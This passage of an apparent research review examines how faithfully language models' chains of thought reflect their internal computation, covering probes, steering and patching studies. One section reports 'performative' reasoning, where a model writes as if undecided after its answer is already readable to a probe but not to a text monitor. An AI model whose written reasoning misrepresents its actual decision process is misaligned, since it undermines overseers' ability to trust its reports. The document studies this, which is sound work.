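When the same model labelled the sample again, it gave 81.5% of the responses the same label. Cox's earlier experiment, with one model on sports sentences, produced fewer incoherent responses. Of 69 responses, 34 were non-entailment and 31 were confabulation. In one steered response, the model wrote that De'Aaron Fox is a basketball player and that a bicycle kick is a common way to score in basketball, and concluded that the sentence was plausible. In another, it correctly wrote that Wayne Rooney is a soccer player and that touchdowns belong to American football, but still accepted a sentence about Rooney throwing a touchdown.

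In cases of confabulation, the steering seems to have changed the steps, which could then have led to the new answer. In cases of non-entailment, the steps did not support the new answer, so the steering must have changed the answer in some other way. Cox and colleagues steered at every position after the prompt, including the answer tokens, and acknowledge that part of the effect may be a direct push towards "yes" or "no" at the end. Steering also left the state at the colon unchanged. The experiment therefore shows that a direction found before the steps can control the answer when added later, but not that the early state normally controls it.

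Esakkiraja and colleagues also steered throughout the response, so the same doubt applies. Their strongest steering changed between 11% and 79% of tool decisions, depending on the model, benchmark and direction. Steering along an unrelated true/false direction changed none. In one example, a user asks for the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool sets the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explains that it cannot play music. After steering, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

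Writing the steps first did not make Qwen3-4B less susceptible to steering. On one benchmark, the strongest steering towards calling a tool worked in 62% of cases when the model reasoned first and in 29% when it did not. The reasoning may have amplified the effect, since each steered sentence became input for the next. But a longer response also contains more positions at which the steering acts, which could also explain the difference.

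Steering worked much less well in GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model. Cox and colleagues could predict its answers on anachronisms with an AUC above 0.9, but steering changed hardly more answers than random directions did. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks* reports steered confabulation in three model families, but less post-hoc reasoning on questions that need step-by-step mathematics.

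### Results that appear during writing

Arithmetic problems let researchers look for each intermediate result separately. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) gave models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". The model writes B = 5 and then A = 6. Kudo and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for every layer and token position to read the value of one variable. They trained each probe on 10,000 problems and tested it on 2,000 problems with different sums.

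At its best position before the first step, the probe read the final answer, A, from Qwen2.5-7B in 17.9% of cases, not far above the rate for guessing a digit, and B in 50.5%. While the model was writing, these figures rose to 97.4% and 100%, and each value became readable a few tokens before it appeared in the text. In the eight other models, which had 3 to 34 billion weights, the probe read the final answer before the first step in at most 26.0% of cases.

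One of the harder problems included an equation the model did not need. The value of the variable in that equation never became reliably readable, either before or during the steps. So the model did not work out everything in the question and then report what was relevant.

Activation patching also supports the view that the model computes its final answer while writing the steps. Kudo and colleagues kept the text fixed and replaced groups of hidden states with states from another problem. Replacing states in the written steps could change the final answer to the other problem's answer, while replacing states in the question had little effect.

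These experiments show what the models had computed before writing, but not what they could compute if they had to answer at once. In Brauer and colleagues' experiments, DeepSeek V3 sometimes worked through a similar system of equations in a single forward pass. In Kudo and colleagues' setting, three worked examples indicated that the model could write down each result, so computing the results early would have had little benefit.

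Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, found an even sharper contrast on parity. They trained a probe to predict a 7-billion-parameter model's final answer at every token. After each of the last four digits the model counted, the average probability the probe assigned to the right answer was 49%, 51%, 51% and then 97%. The probe was still near chance after the second-to-last digit, when the model had only one more digit to read from the question.

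On commonsense and knowledge questions, the same kind of probe could often predict the answer within the first few tokens. But in nearly all tasks, these early predictions were less accurate than the model's direct answers, and much less accurate than its answers after a full chain of thought. Xu and colleagues describe the early signal as a rough gist, though it was still useful for deciding when to skip the steps. With a strict confidence threshold, Qwen3-32B could directly answer 12.4% of MMLU questions and none of the parity problems, while average accuracy over all tasks fell by only 0.03 points.

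A decision that involves no arithmetic can also come late in the reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies models that choose between acting and abstaining. Three quarters of the way through the reasoning, a probe predicted that choice no better than a prediction from the text alone. At the end, the probe's AUC was 0.976.

### Easy and hard questions

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared easy and hard questions within the same models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. The easier set was a corrected version of MMLU, where most questions ask for recall, and the harder one was GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions that often need several steps. All questions had four options. At many points in each chain of thought, they tried to find the model's eventual answer in three ways:

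- a probe that combines the hidden states at all tokens so far;
- a forced answer at that point in the chain;
- a monitor, meaning another language model that read the chain so far and named an answer only if the text pointed to one.

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, while the monitor caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when a model keeps writing as if undecided after its answer is already readable. They measured this by the difference between how fast the probe and the monitor improved over the chain. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast between the two benchmarks was smaller for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227.

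In one MMLU question about the term "New World Order", the probe's confidence in option B was over 90% before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence did not change.

The monitor was instructed not to work out the answer itself, so it was bound to lag behind the probe whenever a chain opened with general remarks. The gap between them measures how much the text reveals at each point, but it is weaker evidence about whether the later tokens help the model reach its answer. The forced answers are better evidence on that question, because R1 could usually reach the same option on MMLU without the rest of the chain.

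Boppana and colleagues also counted the points where R1 reconsidered, backtracked or announced a sudden insight. These points made up 2.0% of the steps in the 215 of 522 MMLU responses where the probe's confidence started above 90% and stayed there, compared with 4.5% in the other responses. They write that these points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief, but the difference is too small to support that claim.

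How early a model's answer can be predicted depends on the model's ability as well as the question. At the start of the same MMLU questions, the final answers of R1's smaller relatives were harder to predict, and for the smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, the probe began near chance. This may explain some of the disagreement between studies, because one model can recall an answer that another has to work out. Training also affects how much a model relies on its steps. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that on commonsense and analytical questions, models distilled from a reasoning model relied heavily on them, while ordinary chat models and other reasoning models often did not.

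Even when a model needs its steps, it may not need all of them. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) left out questions that the model could already answer correctly without steps. They made the model answer after each sentence of its chain and found that its confidence usually jumped in one place. In GPT-OSS-20B, the largest jump on mathematics problems was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The largest jump came 43% to 68% of the way through the chain, depending on the task, compared with 13% to 23% in a Gemma 4 model. So an answer can become stable well before the chain ends, even though the model did not have it at the start.

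### What the probes predict

Some of these results only seem to conflict, because the probes were predicting different things. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict whether a chain of thought would end in a correct answer. The network used the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B from before the first generated token, on three sets of mathematics problems. Half of the responses in each set were correct, so guessing would give 50%. The network was right in 60% to 76.4% of cases, and BERT, an older language model given only the text, in 53.5% to 69.1%.

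The probe's success doesn't show that the models had already solved the problems. When Llama had to answer directly, it solved only about 13% of the algebra problems it got right with steps. A probe could predict success from a model's representation of a problem as familiar or difficult, even if the model didn't represent any answer. Afzal and colleagues suggest that the states encode information about intermediate calculations, but their experiment cannot distinguish that from information about difficulty.

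Even a probe for the answer itself may detect a broader judgement. When Cox and colleagues applied the logit lens to their probe directions, the top tokens included "impossible" for anachronisms and "unlikely" for sports sentences. These directions may therefore represent how odd a sentence seems, which is enough to predict the answer to a yes/no question about oddness. No comparable general impression would give the answer to the cafeteria problem, which is 9.

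A probe applied partway through a chain of thought can also detect a word the model is about to write, which researchers may mistake for a decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, used puzzles in which the model considers several candidates by name. They trained two probes on the hidden state just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate. One identified the candidate about to appear in 96.6% of cases. The other identified the final answer in 22.1%, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing. Accuracy for the final answer was at chance level 16 tokens before the model wrote it in its conclusion, and 85.7% one token before.

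The order reversed in a test of Qwen3-8B on MMLU, where a probe could read the final answer much more easily than the next option the model would mention, even before the model had named any option. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's own wrong answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5%, so it was detecting the model's choice and not just the correct option. This fits the early answers that Boppana and colleagues found on MMLU. But Han and colleagues used different models, positions and probes in the two tests, so they cannot attribute the reversal to the task alone.

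The early signals on anachronisms, tool calls and MMLU are best described as leanings or guesses. Some are very reliable because the question needs little more than recall. None of these probes found a completed multi-step calculation before the first step was written. On tasks where each result depends on the previous one, the answer became readable only after the model had written nearly everything needed to work it out.

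### Why an early answer can still depend on later tokens

Cox gives the example of a strong mathematics student who recognises the answer to an exam question at once, but writes out the derivation and hands in whatever it yields. Someone who could read the student's mind would predict the answer correctly before the first line was written. This would not show that the student ignored the derivation, because the derivation leads to the same answer. The prediction would be wrong only if the derivation led to a different one.

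This happened with R1 on a question about the output of a line of Python code. The probe first predicted the option that would be correct in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as R1 discussed the choices. At step 38, R1 wrote that the question was about Python 3, which has different syntax, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another option. Stopping the chain earlier would have produced a confident but wrong answer.

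The written steps can also raise a model's confidence in an answer without changing the answer. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a forecasting model that had to answer immediately gave the same final answer as it did with reasoning on 67% of questions. With reasoning, it put more probability on the leading candidate in about two thirds of cases. If a forecast includes the model's confidence as well as its first choice, the steps changed some forecasts even where the first choice stayed the same.

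To show that the steps don't affect the final answer, researchers would need to vary the early answer and the steps separately. Let $Y(e,c)$ be the final answer when $e$ is the model's state before the first step and $c$ is the text of the steps. For a given question, the final answer depends on the early state and not on the steps if $Y$ changes with $e$ but stays the same for every $c$ the model might plausibly have written. Probing covers only the unmodified run, in which $e$ and $c$ nearly always favor the same answer, so it can't separate their effects.

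Cox and colleagues vary $c$ by replacing the steps. On anachronisms, the models kept at least 86% of their answers when dots replaced the steps, so the early answer was usually enough without them. But steps that implied the opposite answer changed between 52% and 78% of answers, so the text could override the early answer even though the probe was almost perfect on this task. An unedited chain usually agrees with the early answer, so the test with opposing steps does not show how much the model relies on its own steps.

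Kudo and colleagues instead varied $e$ by replacing hidden states in the question while keeping the written steps the same. The final answer hardly changed, so on those problems the early states had little effect on the answer except through the steps. But the probes had found almost no early answer on those problems, so the result may not hold for questions where the answer is readable before the first step. In the experiments on anachronisms and tool calls, Cox and colleagues and Esakkiraja and colleagues steered the models during writing, so they did not change $e$ alone.

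A researcher could test such questions by replacing the hidden states at the end of the prompt with those from a similar question that has the opposite answer, then making no further changes while the model writes. The model would write its own steps in one version of the test. In the other, the researcher would paste in the original steps token by token and let the model write only the answer. If the answer flipped in both versions, the early state would be able to affect the answer without changing the written steps. If it flipped only when the model wrote new steps, the early state would affect the answer through the tokens, by shaping which steps the model writes.

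## Whether the instruction switches on an internal reasoning state

The instruction "Think step by step" might also change the model's internal state at the end of the prompt in a way that helps it with every question, whatever it then writes. Reading (c) denies this and credits the whole benefit to the step-like tokens that the instruction makes more probable. To refute reading (c), researchers have to find an internal difference between prompts with and without the instruction, and show that it improves answers independently of the text that follows.

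### Comparing activity under the two prompts

In *How Chain-of-Thought Works?*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) counted the active neurons in six models, where a neuron is one unit inside an MLP and is active if its output is above zero. They averaged the counts over all the tokens each model generated. On the algebra questions in AQuA, Llama 3.1 70B had about 790,000 active neurons with a CoT prompt, about 4% fewer than the 820,000 it had with a standard prompt.

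The largest differences were in the last third of the layers. There, CoT lowered the count on tasks with open-ended answers, such as GSM8K, and raised it on tasks with a fixed set of options, such as working out whether a coin ends up heads. Yang and colleagues suggest that CoT narrows the search when the answer is open-ended and makes the model weigh every option when the options are fixed.

A simpler explanation is that the two runs contain different text. One reply is mostly explanation and the other is mostly a bare answer, so we would expect different neurons to be active even if (c) were true. A fair test has to compare the model's states before it writes anything, and then change those states.

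Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, compared two prompts in two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B. The CoT prompt contained three worked examples before a GSM8K question, and the other prompt contained only the question. They took the hidden state after layer 2 at the last token of each prompt and used sparse autoencoders to split it into features. Then they took the 20 features that differed most between the two runs, copied their values from the CoT run into the other run, and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer.

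The correct answer nearly always became more probable in the larger model, while in the smaller one its probability sometimes rose and sometimes fell, in some cases by a lot. The preprint called this a scale threshold, but two models aren't enough to establish a threshold, and in the published abstract Chen and colleagues describe only "a clear contrast for these two scales".

It is unclear what the copied features did. Features picked at random often helped more than the 20 with the largest differences, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the useful information is spread over many features. But they trained a separate autoencoder for each kind of prompt, so feature 7 in one dictionary may not represent the same thing as feature 7 in the other. If the patches mixed the two dictionaries, the ranking would mean little. The worked examples also show the model what an answer looks like, so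 a higher probability for the right number may partly reflect the format. A higher log-probability also may not increase the number of correct answers.

### Steering at the first token

He, Xiong and colleagues looked for features that could start the reasoning by themselves. For each model, they worked at one layer in the middle or later part of the stack (layer 19 in Llama 3.1 8B) and proceeded as follows:

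1. They ran 1,000 GSM8K training questions with both prompts and took the hidden state from which the model predicts the first token of its reply.
2. A sparse autoencoder turned each state into a list of feature activations. For each feature $k$, they computed the difference between its average activations under the two prompts, $\Delta z_k = \mu_k(\text{CoT}) - \mu_k(\text{direct})$, and kept the features with the largest differences.
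3. They steered each of these features separately under the direct prompt, on training questions set aside for this purpose, and kept the ones that consistently helped.

To steer a feature, they raised its input in the autoencoder by a multiple of its usual size (15 times for Llama 3.1 8B). If $z$ is the original list of activations, $\tilde z$ the list after this change and $W$ the matrix that converts activations back into a hidden state, the new hidden state is

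$$h' = h + W(\tilde z - z)$$

An autoencoder never reproduces a hidden state exactly, but its errors cancel here because the researchers added only the difference. They did this at the first generated token and made no further changes.

The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, with the average number of generated tokens in brackets. The two Llama models needed one feature each, the Qwen models five, and the Gemma models ten.

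| Model | Direct prompt | Direct prompt, steered | CoT prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5% (17) | 73.3% (83) | 79.3% (234) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.7% (12) | 88.8% (53) | 96.1% (268) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.9% (14) | 60.6% (357) | 59.7% (400) |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5% (32) | 60.0% (141) | 61.1% (421) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.4% (6) | 74.0% (243) | 78.1% (193) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.2% (5) | 70.9% (101) | 92.7% (181) |

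A single change at one position gave Llama 3.1 8B most of the benefit of a CoT prompt, with about a third of the tokens. Randomly chosen features from the same layer raised its accuracy only to 26.1% on average. The change also overrode the prompt's instruction to give the answer without explanations. Qwen's direct prompt included a marker that turns off written reasoning, but the steered model still wrote out its reasoning. Features found on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, also raised accuracy on GSM8K.

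This is good evidence that something inside the model can cause it to reason. It is much weaker evidence against (c), because accuracy and length rose together in every row of the table. He, Xiong and colleagues found that Llama's top candidates for the first token were answer-like tokens such as "$" and "16" without steering, but that "Let", as in "Let's", ranked first with steering. A model that has written "Let" will probably go on to write steps, and those steps could account for the whole gain.

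The timing fits this explanation. Steering the single Llama feature one token later had much less effect, and with further delay the gain soon almost disappeared. By then, a model that was about to answer directly has often begun writing its numerical answer. He, Xiong and colleagues prefer the explanation that the model needs to enter a reasoning mode early, before it commits to an answer, but their data fit both explanations.

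The steering can have a lasting effect through the first token or through the keys and values it changes in the higher layers at that position, which later tokens can attend to. To separate the two routes, a researcher could keep the word "Let" but replace the altered keys and values with ordinary ones. If accuracy stayed at 73%, the token alone would be enough to explain the effect.

### How much one opening word can do

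Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) come close to this test in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*. They froze all of a model's weights and trained a single steering vector, which they added to the output of one layer at every token. The training rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems.

In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector trained at the last layer closed more than half of the performance gap between the untrained model and one whose weights had all been trained the same way. The last layer's output does not feed into any later layer or into the keys and values at other positions, so the vector can only change the next-token scores. Its entire benefit must therefore come from changing which tokens are chosen.

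The last-layer vector mainly made "To" more likely as the first word of the reply. Sinii and colleagues then removed the vector and added "To" to the end of each prompt. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama 3.1 8B the word was "Step", and adding it also helped, though the last-layer vector closed much less of the gap in that model.

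A vector one layer earlier did better than the last-layer vector in both models. In Qwen it favoured words such as "calculations" over "solution", as well as line breaks and the markers that open a Python comment. This vector could affect later positions through attention, but a vector trained after the last attention step, where, like the last-layer vector, it can only change token scores, reached the same accuracy.

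Vectors in lower layers pushed the final hidden states in a different direction, and some of them may change more than just the wording. The study also concerns training for better mathematics, not the difference between a direct prompt and a CoT prompt. Still, it shows that a large improvement from steering can come entirely from word choice, mostly the choice of the first word.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, compared reasoning models with their base models, the versions from before the reasoning training, and steered the base models throughout the reply. They sorted sentences from the reasoning models' chains into 5 to 15 categories and trained one steering vector per category for the base model. Then they ran both models on the same text as it was generated. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens,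 the researchers checked which category was most active in the reasoning model and added the matching vector to the base model.

Steering recovered about 76% of the accuracy gap on average when the reasoning model had learned through reinforcement learning (rewards for correct answers), and in most of these pairs only 5% to 12% of the tokens needed steering. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, went from 69.5% to 95.5% on GSM8K, compared with 97.2% for the reasoning model. Steering recovered only about a tenth of the gap when the reasoning model had learned by imitating another model's chains of thought.

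In two of the pairs trained with rewards, Venhoff and colleagues replaced the vectors with random ones of the same size, and the base model did worse than with no steering. Choosing the category at random lowered the share of the gap recovered to between 20% and 28%. The choice of vector therefore matters, and the base models apparently had most of the necessary skills already. But the reasoning model processed the text as it was generated and determined when to apply a vector. The researchers had also trained the vectors to make the base model predict the reasoning model's next token. Because this method is designed to change what the model writes, it can't show that an internal state helps independently of the text.

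### Suppressing the features

If the instruction works through these features, removing them should undo its benefit. He, Xiong and colleagues tested this in Qwen3-4B with a CoT prompt. They subtracted the contribution of the top 25 features from the hidden states at layer 29, both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote its response. The table gives accuracy and average token count, with the direct prompt for comparison.

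| Task | Direct prompt | CoT prompt | CoT prompt, features suppressed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 34.5% (32) | 61.1% (421) | 12.1% (479) |
| Logical deduction | 83.2% (13) | 98.8% (458) | 62.8% (401) |
| GPQA | 32.8% (8) | 18.8% (510) | 21.7% (476) |

The model still wrote at length but got far fewer answers right on the first two tasks. Producing many tokens is therefore not enough to make answers accurate, which is consistent with the modest effects of filler tokens. The GPQA results are not very informative, because both CoT conditions did worse than guessing among four options.

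However, the suppressed model also did much worse than the same model with a direct prompt. On GSM8K, the model writes hardly any steps when prompted directly, and it scores 34.5%. If suppression had only switched off a reasoning mode, we might expect accuracy to fall to about that level, but it fell to 12.1%. The intervention probably damaged the model's work more generally. It removed 25 features at every position, including positions where the model was doing arithmetic, and a model that writes wrong steps may then follow them to a wrong answer. Some GSM8K replies may also have hit a length limit before reaching an answer, but this is less likely to explain the drop on logical deduction, where the suppressed replies were shorter than the normal ones.

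Suppressing 25 random features of similar strength would show roughly how much damage suppression does in general. Suppressing the features under study only while the model reads the prompt would be even more informative. If accuracy then fell although the model still wrote steps, the instruction would have done something that helps the model write good steps.

### What the features respond to

A feature that triggers reasoning might represent something shallow, such as a typical opening phrase. He, Xiong and colleagues tested this with a "pseudo-CoT" prompt, which asked Llama 3.1 8B to restate the problem in a step-by-step format, with words such as "First" and "Therefore", but to do no calculations before giving the answer. The feature was less active with this prompt than with the direct prompt. Prompts such as "Solve the problem carefully" activated it strongly, even though they don't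 mention steps.

So the feature does not just detect step-by-step wording in the prompt. It could still signal that a worked solution comes next. Such a signal would be an internal state in the ordinary sense, but it would be consistent with (c), since its function would be to determine what kind of text the model writes.

Another of their measurements suggests that the feature is not what usually triggers a chain of thought. On 200 GSM8K questions, its peak activation over the first 20 tokens averaged 0.10 with a CoT prompt and 0.01 with a direct one. Its correlation with prompt type was 0.14, so the prompt accounts for about 2% of the variation. The standard deviation under CoT was 0.41, four times the average, so the feature was probably inactive in most replies. Raising it to many times its normal level can start a chain of thought, but a CoT prompt seems able to start one without the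 feature. The activation also had no clear relation to whether the answer was right.

The features selected also depend on the questions. Judging by the study's overlap scores, the top 25 features for GSM8K and the top 25 for logical deduction had only about four in common.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, are more sceptical about such features in general. They point out that an autoencoder has to describe each hidden state with few active features, and that this favours simple cues. In their simplified model, a state during reasoning is

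$$h = a v_1 + b g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and $g$ is the rest of the reasoning, spread over $k-1$ other directions. The penalty for active features sets every component below some threshold to zero and shrinks the others. Suppose that $a$ and $b$ are both 1, the threshold is 0.3 and $g$ is spread over 100 directions. The cue survives with a strength of 0.7. The other components have a typical size of 0.1, so nearly all of them disappear, although together they are as large as the cue.

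For each combination of model, layer and dataset, they then selected the 100 features that best separated reasoning text from ordinary web text. Between 45% and 90% of these features, depending on the combination, became more active when the researchers inserted a few words or phrases associated with them into text without reasoning. For each of 248 remaining features, a language model tried to write text unrelated to reasoning that would activate the feature, and to paraphrase real reasoning so that the feature stayed inactive. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

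A feature can fail this strict standard and still cause reasoning. For example, a feature that makes a model write "Let's break down the problem" will often lead the model to do so. Ma and colleagues also steered three of their features in Gemma 3 12B and found that accuracy on two hard benchmarks stayed the same or fell. This is compatible with the gains in the table above because He, Xiong and colleagues kept only features that had already helped when steered. The difference suggests that this selection, rather than the contrast between prompts, made their features useful.

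### Steering without written steps

To test (c), He, Xiong and colleagues would have needed to steer their features while forcing an immediate answer, which they did not do. If steering still helped Llama 3.1 8B solve far more GSM8K problems under that condition, the feature would have to improve the calculation itself. If the gain disappeared, it must have depended on the written steps.

The comparison would need a stricter baseline, because some of the original direct replies probably contained reasoning steps. When Mehrafarin and colleagues told the same model not to show any steps, it scored 8.7% on GSM8K instead of 24.5%.

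The existing data contain one small hint of an internal reasoning state. As a comparison with their autoencoder method, He, Xiong and colleagues steered models using the average difference between hidden states under the two prompts. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on logical deduction from 50.8% to 56.0% while its replies stayed at three tokens. The gain is 13 correct answers out of 250, which could be chance, and the same method added one correct answer for Qwen3-4B and none for Gemma 3 4B.

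The closest thing to a full test comes from Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They changed only the last hidden state of a direct prompt, before the model wrote anything, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For each question, they used patching to sort the states in the model's own chain of thought into those that led the direct run to the correct answer and those that did not. The average of the first group minus half the average of the second gave a direction $v$. They then rotated the direct prompt's state $z$ towards it:

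$$z' = \lVert z \rVert \, \frac{\sin((1-t)\theta)\,\hat z + \sin(t\theta)\,\hat v}{\sin\theta}$$

$\theta$ is the angle between the two directions, hats mark unit vectors, and $t$ is the fraction of the angle rotated, from 0 (no change) to 1 (full rotation). The table gives average accuracy on 25 tasks, with token counts in brackets.

| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
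| Direct prompt | 46% (1) | 52% (1) |
| Quarter rotation | 54% (1) | 56% (1) |
| Half rotation | 71% (5) | 67% (3) |
| Full rotation | 85% (19) | 86% (19) |
| CoT prompt | 69% (197) | 77% (245) |
| Full rotation, one direction per task | 46% (8) | 50% (15) |

With a quarter rotation, accuracy rose by 8 and 4 points although the models wrote only about one token. The written steps cannot explain that gain, but the researchers' method can, because they used the correct answer to each question to decide which states to average. For a yes/no question whose answer is "yes", they selected the states that made the model say "yes", so the direction may do little more than make the model more likely to say that word. On problems that need calculation, the fully rotated models still wrote short steps, and Llama wrote 39 tokens on GSM8K.

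The last row is the better test of a general reasoning state. Averaging the directions of all questions in a task should largely cancel what is specific to each question, including its answer, and keep what they have in common. If the questions shared a useful reasoning state, the averaged direction should still have helped, but it did not, even on the questions it was computed from. This is evidence for (c). However, Mehrafarin and Konstas worked at late layers (layer 29 of 32 in Llama), and a general state might have to be present earlier to affect a calculation.

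An instruction could also change how well a model uses its written steps, which a test that forces an immediate answer would miss. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* describes a direction that, when added to the hidden states of a written step, makes the model rely on that step, even if it contains an error. Subtracting the direction makes the model disregard the step, although the text is unchanged. If a CoT instruction moved the hidden states in a similar way, the same tokens would affect the answer differently with and without the instruction.

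## What the hidden states at written steps contain and how they are used

Once a model has written "23 − 20 = 3", later positions can use both the token "3" and the hidden states computed at its position. Some researchers have traced individual attention heads and neurons to find out which of these a model uses. Others have inserted hidden states from a chain of thought into a run without one.

### A circuit that reads one step at a time

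Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, trained transformers with only two layers and one attention head per layer, which are small enough to follow completely. One of their tasks was parity. The input is a string of bits $x_1, \dots, x_L$ followed by an end-of-input marker, and the chain of thought gives the parity of the bits so far. Each step therefore needs only the previous step and one new bit:

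$$s_t = F(s_{t-1}, x_t)$$

For parity, $F$ is 0 if the two are equal and 1 if they differ.

Suppose the bits are 1, 0, 1, 1. They take up positions 1 to 4, with the marker at position 5, and the correct chain is 1, 1, 0, 1. The model has written the first two steps, so its latest token is a 1 at position 7. It produces the third step as follows:

1. The head in the first layer attends only to the marker and brings its position number, 5, to position 7.
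2. The first MLP calculates 7 − 5 + 1 = 3, so the model needs the third bit.
3. The head in the second layer attends to position 3 and fetches the bit there, which is 1.
4. The second MLP combines this bit with the latest written token, also a 1. They are equal, so the model writes 0.

The attention in the trained models matched this design and hardly varied with the bits in the input. When Cabannes and colleagues removed all other attention, accuracy stayed perfect. When they removed either head's attention to its target, accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing. They also retrained only the second MLP of a bit-copying model on parity, and the model reached 100% accuracy. So the attention heads retrieve the inputs for a step, whatever the task, and the MLP does the calculation.

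This circuit uses only the latest written token and one bit from the question, so reading (d), that the answer depends only on which tokens the model wrote, is true here. The circuit works only if each intermediate result has its own token, which Cabannes and colleagues consider a limitation of transformers.

Even small models do not always learn this circuit. Some models with short hidden states fetched bits only from every other position, and a single-layer model wrote correct parity chains some other way.

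### Neurons that track a state

In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) trained a larger model, similar to GPT-2, on a task related to the cup problem. The model reads a series of rearrangements of five objects and writes the combined result after each one. The researchers used only the 60 rearrangements that take an even number of swaps, so there are 60 possible states. There are 3,600 possible pairs of latest state and next rearrangement, and each state can result from 60 of them.

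Activation patching showed that the late-layer MLPs at the latest position contributed most to choosing the next state. The last MLP accounted for 72% of the rise in the correct state's score. Zhang and colleagues could match 90% of that MLP's neurons to a particular state, because each neuron was active mainly for the pairs that lead to that state.

Zhang and colleagues then put errors into the written states. An error in an older state made almost no difference, but an error in the latest one cut accuracy to 1.7%. Like the parity circuit, the model depended on its latest token and not on the rest of the chain. Pan and colleagues mention robustness to wrong steps, but this model needed special training to tolerate an error in the latest step. Training on chains that contained such errors raised its accuracy on them to 89.6%.

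In the retrained model, a probe could read the correct previous state at the position of the wrong token, in every layer except the last. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model gets this state from hidden states at the preceding position, where it had worked out the correct state before the wrong token appeared. That would count against (d), because the written token gives a different state. But the probe result would also fit if the model redid the step from older tokens still in the text.

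In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained models on chains with some steps left out. A probe at the latest position could then read the next three states, which the text had not yet reached, with the more distant ones appearing in higher layers. So what a model stores at a written step seems to depend partly on how complete and reliable its training chains were.

None of this helped with longer inputs. Models trained on series of up to 20 rearrangements got 86.8% right when the series had 22 rearrangements and none right when it had 30, so they had not learned a method that works for any length.

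### Several routes to the same word

Larger models trained on ordinary text are harder to trace. In *How to think step-by-step*, Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied Llama-2 7B on questions about invented creatures, so that the model couldn't answer from memorised facts. In one question, tumpuses are bright, lempuses are tumpuses, and Max is a lempus. The model has to decide whether Max is bright, and it writes out each reasoning step before it answers.

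When the model is about to write that Max is a "tumpus", that word already appears in the question and in the previous written step. Dutta and colleagues used the logit lens to find attention heads whose output favoured the right word, then traced attention back from those heads to see where the word came from. Some routes led to the question, others to the written steps, and a few to the worked examples in the prompt, where the same word had a different role.

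The routes led mostly to the question when the model copied a fact, but more of them led to the written steps when it combined two facts, as in concluding that Max is a tumpus. All the heads that wrote the answer were at about layer 16 or later in the 32-layer network.

This helps explain why many edits to written steps leave the answer unchanged. If a researcher corrupts the word "tumpuses" in the chain, some attention heads can still get it from the question. But Dutta and colleagues traced the routes without blocking any of them, so they did not measure how much each contributes. They also left out the MLPs, which did most of the computation in the smaller model that Zhang and colleagues studied.

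A model can also read a result from a position that does not state it. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) describes this in ordinary prompts. The experimenters changed one value in a prompt and updated the KV cache only at that value. The model's decision changed little, and the value's position accounted for less than 1% of it. The model had already computed what the old value implied and stored the conclusion at later positions, such as punctuation and line breaks. When the experimenters updated the cache at the positions after the value and then disabled the most influential of them, the model went back to its old decision.

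If chains of thought work the same way, the full stop after "23 − 20 = 3" could matter more than the 3. The closest evidence from text that a model wrote itself is in *MEMENTO*, where accuracy fell when the software recomputed the states of written summaries without the reasoning they summarised. Brauer and colleagues found a similar dependence on the states stored at rows of identical dots.

### Moving one hidden state into a direct run

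In their patching study, Mehrafarin and colleagues tested whether a single hidden state from a chain of thought is enough for the model to solve the problem. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K with a CoT prompt and stored the hidden states at every token it wrote. Then they ran the same question with a direct prompt, replaced the hidden state at the last position of the prompt with one of the stored states from the same layer, and let the model continue. They repeated this for every token in the chain and about half of the layers.

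At least one patch led to the right answer on 99.5% of the questions, compared with 84.6% for the CoT prompt and 8.7% for the direct prompt. This includes 205 of the 211 questions on which the chain had ended in a wrong answer. Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that hidden states often contain enough information to solve a problem even when the chain fails.

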